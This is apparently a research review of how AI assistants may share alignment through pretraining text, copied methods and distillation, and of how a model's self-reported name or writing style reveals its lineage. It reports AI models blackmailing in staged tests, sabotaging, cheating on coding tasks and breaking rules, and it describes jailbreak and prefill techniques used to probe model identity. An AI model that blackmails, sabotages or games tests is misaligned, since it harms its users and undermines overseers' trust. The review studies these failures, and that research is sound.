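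Models can also learn bad characters from web data. When Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning and mentioned a secret goal, the model continued by naming the goal as making paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training rewarded this.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) also provides evidence from inside the networks. It found patterns of internal activity that correspond to character traits within the first 0.22% of Olmo 3's pretraining, and the same patterns could still push the finished assistant toward or away from a trait. It studied only four traits, though. Marks and colleagues add that current methods may be best at finding whatever a model reuses from pretraining, which would make their account look better supported than it is. They are also unsure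 how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains.

### Experiments that change the text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of whether text about AI affects how a model behaves. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the material about AI. One model got ordinary web text. Another got text with almost everything about AI removed, which meant replacing about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two got ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, such as news articles, lectures and science fiction, in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice. The AI behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

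They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an assistant designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of these scenarios. Tice and colleagues took the rest from a textbook and wrote no documents to match them.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
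|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so a rate of 45% is closer to chance than to a consistent preference for the misaligned action. The good documents had a much larger effect than the bad ones, and their effect carried over to the textbook questions.

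Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, using 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model trained on good documents did so 9% of the time. That gap of 25 percentage points was down from 36 before post-training. The model trained on bad documents behaved better than the ordinary one afterwards, possibly because clear descriptions of misconduct make it easier to train away.

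Two features of the study's design limit what it shows about contamination. Most of the web text came from DCLM, a public corpus of pages collected before 2023, so hardly any of it can be ChatGPT's writing. The ordinary model's behavior therefore reflects what people wrote about AI, not leaked chatbot conversations. But existing assistants, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, wrote the synthetic documents, so the fall to 9% is partly due to a new model learning from older assistants how an assistant should behave.

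In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same kind of document on a much stronger model, about the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, researchers at the company trained one version of the model on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about good AIs and another on the same number about bad AIs. A third version received neither set. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

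On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller and all the scores were much better. On seven chat tests, the good and bad documents mostly led to similar results, though the good ones led to less blackmail and the bad ones to better scores on a benchmark about concern for human well-being. Both kinds did at least as well as no documents, so perhaps training on text about alignment helped, regardless of how the AI in the text behaved. In agentic tests, where a model could cheat on impossible coding tasks or secretly break rules, the three versions did not differ significantly on average. Scores on all the chat tests except blackmail improved during reinforcement learning, and this further training had a larger effect than the documents.

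These results conflict less than they seem to. Both teams found an effect on questions that resemble the documents. Only OpenAI tested tasks very different from the documents, because Tice and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter model can't do agentic work. The post-training also differed greatly. Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning but included safety examples, and OpenAI did the reverse. OpenAI's model scored well from the start, which left less room for improvement.

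OpenAI added about 340 million tokens later in training, while Tice and colleagues spread 5.5 billion over their whole run. The smaller amount and later timing probably aren't the main reason for the difference in results. When Tice and colleagues added only about 500 million tokens of good documents in the last 1% of base training, the post-trained model chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they added such documents throughout.

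Anthropic has had better results with a strong model. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a base model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written description of how Claude should behave. The rate of blackmail in a staged test fell from 65% to 19%, and they report that the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. Anthropic's documents may have had more effect because they explained the values and character of one particular assistant, while OpenAI's only showed unrelated AIs making good choices. However, blackmail is also the one chat test on which OpenAI's good documents clearly helped.

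Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined how easily later training undoes such effects. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages, and midtrained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow a fair-minded charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew. When the two later pointed to different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they replaced 164 of the fine-tuning assignments with ones that favoured the cheaper crew, that figure fell to 13%. The model still endorsed the charter when they asked about it in conversation.

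Nothing else in the model's pretraining supported the invented world, whereas real assistants appear all over the web, so actual contamination may be harder to override. Most of the tests also used a single training run. Still, the result suggests that contamination links models more weakly than distillation does. A company's own examples can displace what its model learned about assistants from the web, and xAI presumably pretrained Grok on much the same web data as other developers used. Contamination should matter most in situations that a company's post-training doesn't cover.

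### Shared methods, rules, tests and staff

Most developers turn a base model into an assistant in a similar way because they learned the method from the same few papers. In 2022 OpenAI described InstructGPT, for which about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings and used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. Anthropic published a similar method a month later. At the end of that year it published Constitutional AI, in which a model judges and revises answers according to written principles, which replaces much of the human labour.

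*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveys the public documents for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The developers all aim for some version of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, goals that Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed in 2021. Chalkidis found no developer that had contested these goals or changed them much, and describes Askell's group as an "undeclared authority" for the whole industry.

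Copying a method is different from copying data. Suppose a company reads the InstructGPT paper, hires its own raters and trains its own base model on their choices. This is a new test of a known method, because the attempt could fail. If it succeeds, that is evidence that other developers can reproduce the method's results, but almost no evidence about whether they could have discovered the method independently.

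A company that trains on ChatGPT's answers gives up more independence than one that only copies OpenAI's training method. It adopts OpenAI's decisions about particular cases, including the bad ones, so its model's success on those cases isn't even a new test of the method. Copying the method and copying the answers should also spread different faults. Raters tend to like answers that agree with them, so any team that trains on human preferences risks producing a model that flatters its users, even if the team uses its own raters. But the method alone wouldn't cause another company's model to use one of ChatGPT's pet phrases.

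Some sharing falls between the two. Meta trained Llama 2's reward models on about 1.4 million of its own comparisons and, Chalkidis notes, on public data from Anthropic and OpenAI. In Anthropic's dataset of about 160,000 comparisons, an Anthropic model wrote the answers and people chose between them. A reward model learns those choices, so Llama 2 inherited some of the preferences of Anthropic's crowdworkers without imitating Claude.

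Companies also borrow each other's written rules. Anthropic's 2023 constitution took principles from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and from the rules for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot. OpenAI publishes its own rules as the Model Spec. Similar rules will lead to similar refusals, which makes the resemblance between assistants less surprising. But this weakens the optimistic argument only slightly, because developers who train their models on similar rules can still provide independent evidence of how hard it is to get a model to follow them.

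Shared tests are a bigger problem, because people rely on tests to know whether training achieved its goal. The tests in OpenAI's midtraining study included an adapted version of Anthropic's blackmail scenario and questions modelled on another Anthropic study. If all developers look for the same failures, they will fix those and may all miss the same other failures.

Kutasov and colleagues show how this can happen inside a single company. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on invented scenarios resembling its blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate dropped to nearly zero. Yet in situations unlike the training scenarios, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The near-zero rates that Leike reports from Sonnet 4.5 onward are therefore weaker evidence of alignment for that model than for its successors. In later experiments, training on a much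 smaller set of conversations in which Claude advised users on their own ethical dilemmas lowered the failure rate just as much and also improved results on a broader audit.

People who change employers also carry methods between companies, including unwritten knowledge of which failures to look for and which fixes work. Leike helped write an influential 2017 paper on learning from human preferences while he was at DeepMind, then worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI, and now works at Anthropic. Amanda Askell co-wrote the InstructGPT paper and the paper that introduced Constitutional AI. Dario Amodei, another author of the 2017 paper, left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. It is hard to estimate how much this matters, but it affects the companies that otherwise look most independent. Even if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google never trained on each other's outputs, they did not develop their alignment methods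 independently.

### Human writing as a common cause

The optimistic argument could still hold despite copying if human writing alone is enough to produce a well-behaved assistant, and some evidence supports this. The fourteen sample conversations of 2021 turned a base model into a rudimentary assistant more than a year before ChatGPT existed. Lu and colleagues, as described by Marks and colleagues, also found a pattern of internal activity that tracks how assistant-like a character is. By this measure, the default character in finished assistants is close to helpful human professionals. The same pattern exists in the base models, where it seems to represent human characters of that sort. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned a model only on third-person stories about people, and the model's assistant took on traits of the human characters it resembled. Much of an assistant's good behavior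 could therefore come from the nurses, teachers and librarians described in its pretraining data.

But Cosmos Institute admits that models also inherit people's faults. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) argues that post-training assembles an assistant from fragments of many speakers, so the result may be a patchwork that nobody intended.

Text about AI seems to be a particularly bad influence on models. In an experiment by Tice and colleagues, a model behaved better on their test questions when its training data contained almost nothing about AI. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the blackmail by Claude 4 models to similar text. Nearly all of the safety training for those models was ordinary chat. Kutasov and colleagues think that when a test instead gave the model tools and threatened its existence, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story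 would. In a related test of sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

Training on the same science fiction would also explain why models from several companies attempted blackmail in the same tests, so a shared failure isn't necessarily a sign of distillation.

Human writing probably makes good conduct easy to select in training when an assistant's work resembles that of helpful people, such as answering questions or giving advice. It is a less reliable source of good conduct when an AI acts on its own, because many of the examples come from fiction and a lot of them show bad conduct. Human writing may account for most of the good conduct of chatbots, but developers had to add training for the agentic systems that companies now sell, and they used shared methods to do it.

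The contribution of AI text is also becoming harder to isolate, because a company that pretrains a model today collects human writing and the output of earlier assistants from the same web pages. Tice and colleagues' filter doesn't separate the two either, since it removed science fiction, safety research and news about chatbots together.

Any help from human writing may also shrink as companies spend more on reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues expect much larger post-training would give models more opportunity to develop goals that don't belong to any character from pretraining. They had not noticed their account becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they think it plausible that it will.

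## What it shows when a model says it is ChatGPT or Claude

AI text on the web also complicates the most popular evidence of copying, which is a model's own answer when asked who it is. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, users posted screenshots in which it identified itself as Claude, and many people treated these as proof of distillation. But a model can't look up how its developer trained it. It produces a name as it produces any other text, by predicting a likely continuation. Training on Claude's outputs can make "Claude" likely, but so can training on web pages about Claude. The developer can then make any name unlikely by training against it.

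### How often models give the wrong name

In March 2026 a researcher had Claude send 32 prompts to each of 102 models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Most of the prompts asked for a name or an introduction, in English or Chinese. Others only said "hi", and one gave the model's official name and asked whether that was what it was. With repeats, this came to about 5,700 requests. The researcher left out the system prompt, the hidden instructions in which a company usually tells its assistant its name. The survey excluded another 25 models, including Grok 4, because every available provider added its own hidden instructions. A program then searched the answers and any visible reasoning for the names of other models and companies.

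The number of models that claimed to be a different model is 36 in the write-up's summary and 38 in its results. The higher figure is probably right, because the results also mention 64 models that always gave their official name. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale had the highest rate of wrong identities (77%), followed by Kimi K2.5 (39%), Step 3.5 Flash (27%), Mercury 2 (23%) and DeepSeek V3 (16%). DeepSeek V3 called itself ChatGPT, even in its reasoning, and Kimi K2.5 introduced itself as Claude in reply to just "hi".

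Claude Sonnet 4.6, two Mistral models and several Qwen models gave wrong names only when asked in Chinese. Sonnet 4.6 said it was ChatGPT in answer to one Chinese prompt and DeepSeek in answer to another. Anthropic has little reason to train Claude on DeepSeek's outputs. A simpler explanation is that an assistant that appears on a Chinese web page is much more likely to be DeepSeek than Claude, so a model that has learned this will sometimes say it is DeepSeek.

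A later survey put eight short questions in eight languages to 190 models and collected five answers to each. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. Wrong names made up about 8% of all answers, so a minority of models must account for most of them. Given enough users, someone will eventually get a screenshot of almost any model giving a wrong name.

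The pattern of wrong names is more informative than the fact that they occur. When Kimi K2 and two of its successors gave a wrong name, it was Claude 95% to 100% of the time. A model called Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name 88% of the time, but its answers were spread across more than a dozen identities, and the most common one made up less than half of them. Perceptron Mk1 seems to have no settled name, whereas something specific must have led the Kimi models to call themselves Claude. The cause need not be distillation. The assistant versions of Olmo were just as consistent in calling themselves ChatGPT, and ChatGPT appears tens of millions of times in Olmo's pretraining data.

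Leading questions also produced errors. When the researchers asked models "Are you Qwen?", "Are you Claude?" and so on, the models said yes to Qwen most often, and almost none said yes to Mistral or Llama. The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, also gave wrong names significantly more often through Google's cloud service than through Anthropic's own.

### Getting past the official name

Most developers train their assistants to give the right name, so asking a model directly may not reveal what it learned earlier. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tried to get around this with jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model ignore its usual rules. The researchers started with 50 prompts and attached questions about the model's developer, partners, industry, technology and location. A program called GPTFuzz kept the prompts that worked and rewrote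 them into new ones. GPT-4o mini compared each answer with a true statement about who had made the model.

The answers were scored in three ways. The loose score counts any answer that contradicts the true statement. The strict score counts only answers in which a model claims to be another known model, such as Claude or GPT. The hard score also requires that the prompt contained no words about identity, to rule out cases where the question suggested the answer.

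Of the eight models, GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave the most suspicious answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost none. DeepSeek-V3 had a loose score of 34%, a strict score of 25% and a hard score of 7%, which suggests that the wording of the prompts caused many of its false claims. When Lee and colleagues checked samples by hand, they agreed with at least 96% of the strict cases GPT-4o mini flagged. So they could be fairly confident that a model had made a false claim, but the check didn't show why it had.

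Roughly a third of Qwen-Max's strict cases involved Claude. In one, the model described itself as helpful, harmless and honest in nearly the same words as Claude. The open Qwen 2.5 models mostly named GPT. Alibaba made all of these models and presumably used similar web data for them, so the difference is better evidence about post-training than either set of claims alone.

Lee and colleagues also compared base models with the finished assistants. These are the strict scores:

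| Model | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.8% | 8.2% |

The paper concludes that base models show a higher degree of distillation than assistants. This can't be literally true of the training data, because an assistant is trained on everything its base model was trained on, and more. The paper's own discussion supports a better explanation, that base models pick up other models' names from the web and post-training then hides them. Qwen 2.5 72B's strict score of zero shows that Alibaba trained it well on its own name, but not whose answers Alibaba used.

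Microsoft's Phi-4 shows the same problem. Lee and colleagues describe it as explicitly designed to distil GPT, yet it didn't get the highest score. Most of its answers named Microsoft as its developer, either alone or together with OpenAI, and neither answer counted as a false identity. Lee and colleagues infer that Microsoft had carefully prepared the data about Phi-4's identity.

Jailbreaks also create false claims, because many of them ask the model to play a character. In one example, Llama 3.1, answering as a character called SIM, attributed its development to OpenAI and mentioned the year 2046. Some models invented an assistant called "PersonGPT", and Llama, Gemini and GPT made up an answer when asked who had developed it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some of their prompts contained role-play or strong hints, and recommend building a jailbreak specifically for identity.

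### Kimi K3

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, tested K3 soon after its release. K3 claimed to be Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* (2026). *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* (2026) reports that he ran the same questions on a Qwen model and a GPT model, and neither claimed to be Claude in 48 answers. This makes it unlikely that his questions would lead just any model to claim to be Claude, though zero in 48 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. K3's claims also depended strongly on phrasing, and most came from a single version of the question.

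A single rate for how often K3 calls itself Claude therefore means little without the wording of the question. thezvi's *On Kimi K3* quotes a user who put the rate at one answer in ten. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* asked K3 directly on 17 July, with an empty system prompt, and K3 called itself Kimi six times and Claude four times. With only ten answers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%. When told outright that it was Claude, K3 agreed only half the time, so even this model had no stable identity as Claude.

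Three days later, on 20 July, K3 no longer claimed to be Claude in any of 40 new answers, and it gave its own name all ten times it was asked directly. The experimenters suspect that Moonshot fixed the problem on its servers. If so, anyone who first tested K3 that day would have seen no sign of Claude, even though Moonshot had used the same data to build it.

Greenblatt's most specific finding came from prefill, a technique where the tester writes the first words of a model's answer and lets the model continue. K3 then produced dated names such as claude-opus-4-5-20251101, which programmers use to request a particular version of Claude. The real Claude models never give these names when describing themselves, so K3 can't have learned them by imitating what Claude says about itself. It could have learned them from logs of requests to Claude, where the name appears beside the answer, and that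 would point toward bulk collection. But programmers also put these names in public code and documentation. According to thezvi, K3's training data reportedly runs to early 2026, so it could easily have included such pages.

Reports differ on what Greenblatt's tests show. Colville, in *Moonshot, Revisited* (2026), reports that Greenblatt concluded Moonshot had used data from an older Claude model but not from frontier models like Fable 5, which contradicts the White House's accusation. Shen, in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026), reports that other researchers saw no good evidence for the distillation claims. Colville adds that datasets advertised as Fable 5 outputs for distillation are openly available on Hugging Face, so a company could train on Claude's answers without sending Claude a request.

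Moonshot may have trained K3 harder against calling itself ChatGPT than against calling itself Claude. Greenblatt found that when K3 reasoned about which creators it shouldn't claim, it mentioned OpenAI three times as often as Anthropic. Many open models used to call themselves ChatGPT, and their developers have had years to train this out of them. If Moonshot did focus on ChatGPT, K3 would be more likely to say "Claude" even if both names were equally common in its training data.

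An indirect question could get around this kind of training. Jan Betley, quoted by thezvi, found that Claude gives a lower probability of the AI bubble bursting when the question is about investing in Anthropic, and reported that K3 does the same. A developer is less likely to notice such a bias than a wrong name, but two models might also share a bias toward Anthropic because they were trained on the same articles about it.

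### Teaching a model to call itself Claude

In July 2026, a group of researchers tested how much training it takes to change what a model calls itself. They took 1,000 everyday questions from a public dataset with human-written answers, then collected new answers from six teacher models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They left out questions that involved playing a chatbot and removed any question or answer that mentioned AI or a model's identity. The second filter removed only about 1.2% of the material.

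They fine-tuned a separate copy of each student model on each teacher's answers, and a control copy on the human answers, using a method that trains a small set of added parameters. They then asked every copy 22 questions about its identity, eight times each, and had GPT-4.1 mini classify each copy's 176 answers.

The effect was clearest in the 32-billion-parameter base version of Olmo 3. After training on Sonnet 4's answers, it claimed to be Claude in 52.8% of samples, compared with 2.8% for the copy trained on human answers. With Sonnet 5's answers, the figure was 54.0%. The fine-tuning data contained nothing identifying who had written the answers. A commenter on *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* thought K3's claims needed a stranger explanation than distillation, since a company could automatically replace "Claude" with its own model's name in the training data. This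 experiment shows that a company could remove every mention of Claude and still end up with a model that claims to be Claude.

The researchers' explanation is that Olmo had already learned what Claude's writing looks like from pretraining text in which the speaker calls itself Claude. Fine-tuning then taught Olmo to write in that style, so when someone asked its name, it said Claude, as the speaker in such text would. This is close to the idea of persona selection.

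Before any fine-tuning, Olmo identified itself as a GPT model in 25.6% of samples. Training it on answers written by people, as a control, raised this to 45.5%, partly because it named some AI model more often. With GPT-4o's answers, the rate was 70.5%. So a company could pay people to write all its example answers, avoid every competitor's model, and still produce an assistant that says it is ChatGPT almost half the time.

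Olmo's makers publish its pretraining data, in which the researchers found 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT, nearly a thousand times the 65,831 mentions of DeepSeek. ChatGPT is therefore the obvious guess for an assistant with no other information about itself. The imbalance may also explain why training Olmo on DeepSeek-V3's answers barely changed what it called itself. Training on answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.5 also had little effect. For GPT-5.5, the researchers suggest this is because its style has moved away from the ChatGPT style that dominates the data.

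Across the nine base models tested, the effect was larger in those with more recently collected training data. Only Pythia showed no significant increase in claims to be GPT after training on GPT-4o's answers. Its pretraining text predates ChatGPT, so it had not learned to associate GPT-4o's style with a name.

To separate style from content, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite Sonnet 4's answers in crude "caveman" English without formatting. They trained three assistants on the rewritten answers, choosing those that the original answers had affected most. In two of them the effect almost disappeared, so style had caused most of it. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, the effect fell from 66 percentage points to 28, so the content of Claude's answers seems to have contributed as well.

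Of the ten finished assistants the researchers tested, DeepSeek-V3.1 and the largest Qwen 3.5 model changed the most, while Nvidia's Nemotron models hardly changed. Only some of the Chinese models shifted strongly toward Claude or Gemini. The other models may just have had stronger training on their own names, so these shifts don't establish that the Chinese models had already learned from Claude or Gemini. The base versions of two models, one from Alibaba and one from Google, changed much more than their assistant versions did. The researchers aren't sure whether their method could be used to detect distillation.

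The fine-tuned models usually got their teacher's version wrong. They tended to name an older, more widely discussed model from the same family. For example, Qwen 3.5 identified itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet after training on Sonnet 4's outputs. K3's mention of Opus 4.5 therefore can't rule out training on Fable, since a model may name an older Claude only because its training data discussed that version most.

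A model can also start calling itself Claude without adopting Claude's views. The large Qwen model claimed to be Claude in 0.6% of samples before it was trained on Claude's answers and in 40.3% afterward. The researchers then asked the trained model 20 questions on subjects that are politically sensitive in China, five times each. It called Taiwan an inalienable part of China all five times, whereas Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o hedged every time. The training consisted of a thousand ordinary answers, so a company that trained on millions of Claude's outputs, some of them political, might get a different result.

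The researchers call the work exploratory, and they did only one training run per combination. Small differences between models may be noise, but the jump from 2.8% to 52.8% is too large to be noise.

### How much weight a name deserves

These results imply two kinds of error in inferring how a model was trained from the name it gives. A false positive is a model that claims another's name although its developer never trained it on that model's outputs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 calling itself DeepSeek is probably one. The Olmo copy that called itself GPT after learning only from human answers is a demonstrated case, at least for fine-tuning. A false negative is a model that learned from another but gives its own name because its developer trained it to. Phi-4 is close to being one, and K3 may have become one within three days.

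Bayes' rule shows how much a claim should change someone's mind. Let $D$ mean that a developer trained a model heavily on Claude's outputs, and let $E$ be an observation about what the model calls itself. Then

$$\frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(\text{not } D \mid E)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid \text{not } D)}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times as often the observation occurs when $D$ is true as when $D$ is false. Nobody knows the real rates, so the following numbers are invented.

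Suppose someone gives $D$ a probability of 25% before testing a model, which is odds of 1 to 3. Suppose also that 50% of heavily distilled models call themselves Claude at least once in a large survey, and that 20% of other models do too. One such claim has a likelihood ratio of 50/20, or 2.5, which raises the odds to 2.5 to 3 and the probability of $D$ to about 45%. So someone who doubted that the developer distilled Claude should be undecided after seeing a screenshot of the claim.

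A more specific observation is stronger evidence. Suppose that 30% of distilled models often call themselves Claude in English and rarely use any other wrong name, while only 3% of other models do this. The ratio is now 10, and the probability of distillation rises from 25% to 77%. The older Kimi models fit this description much better than Sonnet 4.6 does. Testers who want a high ratio should therefore look for claims that a model makes consistently in answer to neutral questions and that comparable models don't make.

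Now suppose developers train most of their models to avoid the wrong name, so the two rates drop to 5% and 0.5%. Seeing the pattern is as informative as before, because the ratio is still 10. But not seeing it is now almost uninformative, because it lowers the probability only from 25% to 24%, whereas under the original rates it lowered the probability to 19%.

More screenshots of the same model don't each multiply the ratio again, because they all reflect the same training. How often a model makes these claims also doesn't measure how much its developer copied. Training on a thousand answers was enough to make Olmo call itself Claude in half of its samples, while Phi-4 learned far more from GPT and seldom made such claims.

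If a model consistently claims to be another model, that is a fair reason to treat it as possibly dependent on the other when counting independent attempts at alignment. Its good behaviour may still have come from elsewhere. Finding few or no such claims gives hardly any reason to treat a model as independent. For example, Lee and colleagues' low scores for Claude and Doubao can't establish that Anthropic and ByteDance aligned their models independently.

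## Measuring similarity between models to infer common ancestry

Developers can train a model to give the right name more easily than they can change all its other habits, so several groups of researchers have tried to infer how models are related by comparing what they write. Their tests look for two kinds of descent. Descent through weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) occurs when a developer downloads an open model and trains it further. Descent through text occurs when a developer trains a separate model on another model's answers. The best-validated tests detect descent through weights, but the disputes over Claude and GPT are about descent through text.

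### Comparing the next few characters

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrowed a method from population genetics. Geneticists compare two populations by how often each variant of a gene occurs in them. Yax and colleagues treated the opening of a text as the gene and each continuation as a variant. They cut off lines from mathematics and programming datasets after 20 to 100 characters, gave each model 128 of these openings 32 times each, and recorded the first four characters of every continuation. The similarity of two models is

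$$S = \frac{\sum_g \sum_a P_1(a \mid g)\,P_2(a \mid g)}{\sqrt{\sum_g \sum_a P_1(a \mid g)^2 \; \sum_g \sum_a P_2(a \mid g)^2}}$$

where $P_1(a \mid g)$ is the share of the first model's attempts at opening $g$ that began with $a$. The score is 1 if both models produce every continuation equally often and 0 if their continuations never overlap. An algorithm from genetics then uses the distances, $-\log S$, to draw a family tree. The openings have to leave room for variety. "May the force be with" would be useless, because every model continues with "you".

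The makers of five descendants of a Mistral model had disclosed the models' ancestry. For these models, the tree built from the mathematics openings matched the true tree, while the one built from the programming openings had the right branches but the root in the wrong place. Across 111 open and 45 closed models, the method mostly grouped models by family.

The method also wrongly grouped together OPT, Pythia, Falcon and some early GPT-3 models, which come from different organisations. Yax and colleagues note that OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models were trained on versions of the same public web archive, so shared pretraining text can make unrelated models look related. The similarity score also reflects ability, since a formula based on it predicted benchmark results for model families it had not been fitted to, with an average correlation of 0.68. Results for closed assistants are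 less reliable because their services add hidden markers to each prompt, so the models aren't continuing exactly the same text.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, asked a narrower question, which is whether someone made model $g$ by adapting model $f$. They gave both models $T$ short random prompts with no obvious continuation and counted how often the next token matched:

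$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_j) = g(x_j)\right]$$

No particular value of $\mu$ proves descent, so the researchers also measured how often $g$ matched a set of control models that were not its ancestors. For each control, a statistical test gives the probability of a gap this large if $f$ were no closer to $g$ than the control is. With $m$ controls, the smallest of these probabilities must be below $0.05/m$, the next below $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on. The method reports descent only if $f$ is significantly closer to $g$ than every control is.

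On two collections totaling over 600 models, with 3,000 prompts per model, the method found 80–90% of the real links, and 90–95% of the links it reported were real. Using more prompts helped it find more descendants but also produced more false links between models that were similar but unrelated. The results also depended heavily on the choice of controls. With only four random controls, fewer than 10% of the reported links in the more varied collection were real.

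The models in these collections had at most 4 billion parameters, and nobody had tried to disguise them. The method is also a poor fit for the dispute over Claude, because a Qwen model trained on Claude's answers could still match other Qwen models more often than it matched Claude. The test would then find no link to Claude.

A newer test, *Stemma* (2026), needs only text from the suspected model, plus the source model's next-token probabilities. Anthropic could run it with Claude as the source, but outsiders without those probabilities could not. The test also classifies two models as unrelated if their only connection is similar training.

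### Comparing whole answers

Researchers can also train a classifier to recognise which assistant wrote an answer, then run it on a suspected student's answers to see whose writing they most resemble. This at least tests for descent through text. But an ordinary classifier has to pick from a fixed list of models, so it will pick one even if the real teacher isn't on the list or there was no teacher. It may also fail if the developer rewrites the teacher's answers before training on them, as the "caveman" experiment suggests.

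Lee and colleagues, whose jailbreak tests are described in the previous section, also had an AI judge compare models' answers. The judge rated each pair from 1 (very dissimilar) to 5 (nearly identical) for style, logical structure and content. The first six rows below show averages over general, mathematical and conversational prompts, and the rest are for mathematics only.

| Model | Compared with | Similarity |
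|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 4.24 |
| Qwen-Max | GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 4.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 4.10 |
| Phi-4 | GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 4.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 3.74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 3.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1-preview | 4.68 |
| OpenAI o1 | OpenAI o1-preview | 4.50 |
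| Qwen 32B trained on R1's outputs | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.77 |
| Llama 8B trained on R1's outputs | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.24 |

The paper treats a high score as a sign of distillation, but its own results for known students are evidence against this. DeepSeek made the last two models by training them on R1's outputs, yet they resemble R1 less than R1 resembles o1-preview. R1 even scores higher than o1, which comes from the same company as o1-preview. Two strong models that solve a problem correctly will often write similar solutions, while a small student may fail to reproduce its teacher's. Lee and colleagues showed that training a Qwen model on the reference answers raised its score from 3.55 to 4.22 between the first and third pass on one set of prompts. But they trained and tested it on the same material, so the result shows that copying can raise the score but doesn't rule out other causes of a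 high score.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended prompts from real users' conversations and collected 50 answers to each from over 70 models. They analysed 25 of these models in detail. A separate model turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The cosine similarity of two such lists is close to 1 for texts that mean nearly the same thing and near 0 for unrelated ones.

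The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with a Qwen model and 0.81 with GPT-4o. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Jiang and colleagues couldn't identify why the answers were so similar, but suggested shared data pipelines or contamination by synthetic data as possible causes.

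For comparison, Jiang and colleagues reported that randomly paired answers had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that random pairs mostly answer different questions, so any two relevant answers to the same question would look alike by comparison. Using answers from 43 of the original models, they paired answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the bottom of the range Jiang and colleagues found between models. Between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, the level the original paper treated as strong convergence.

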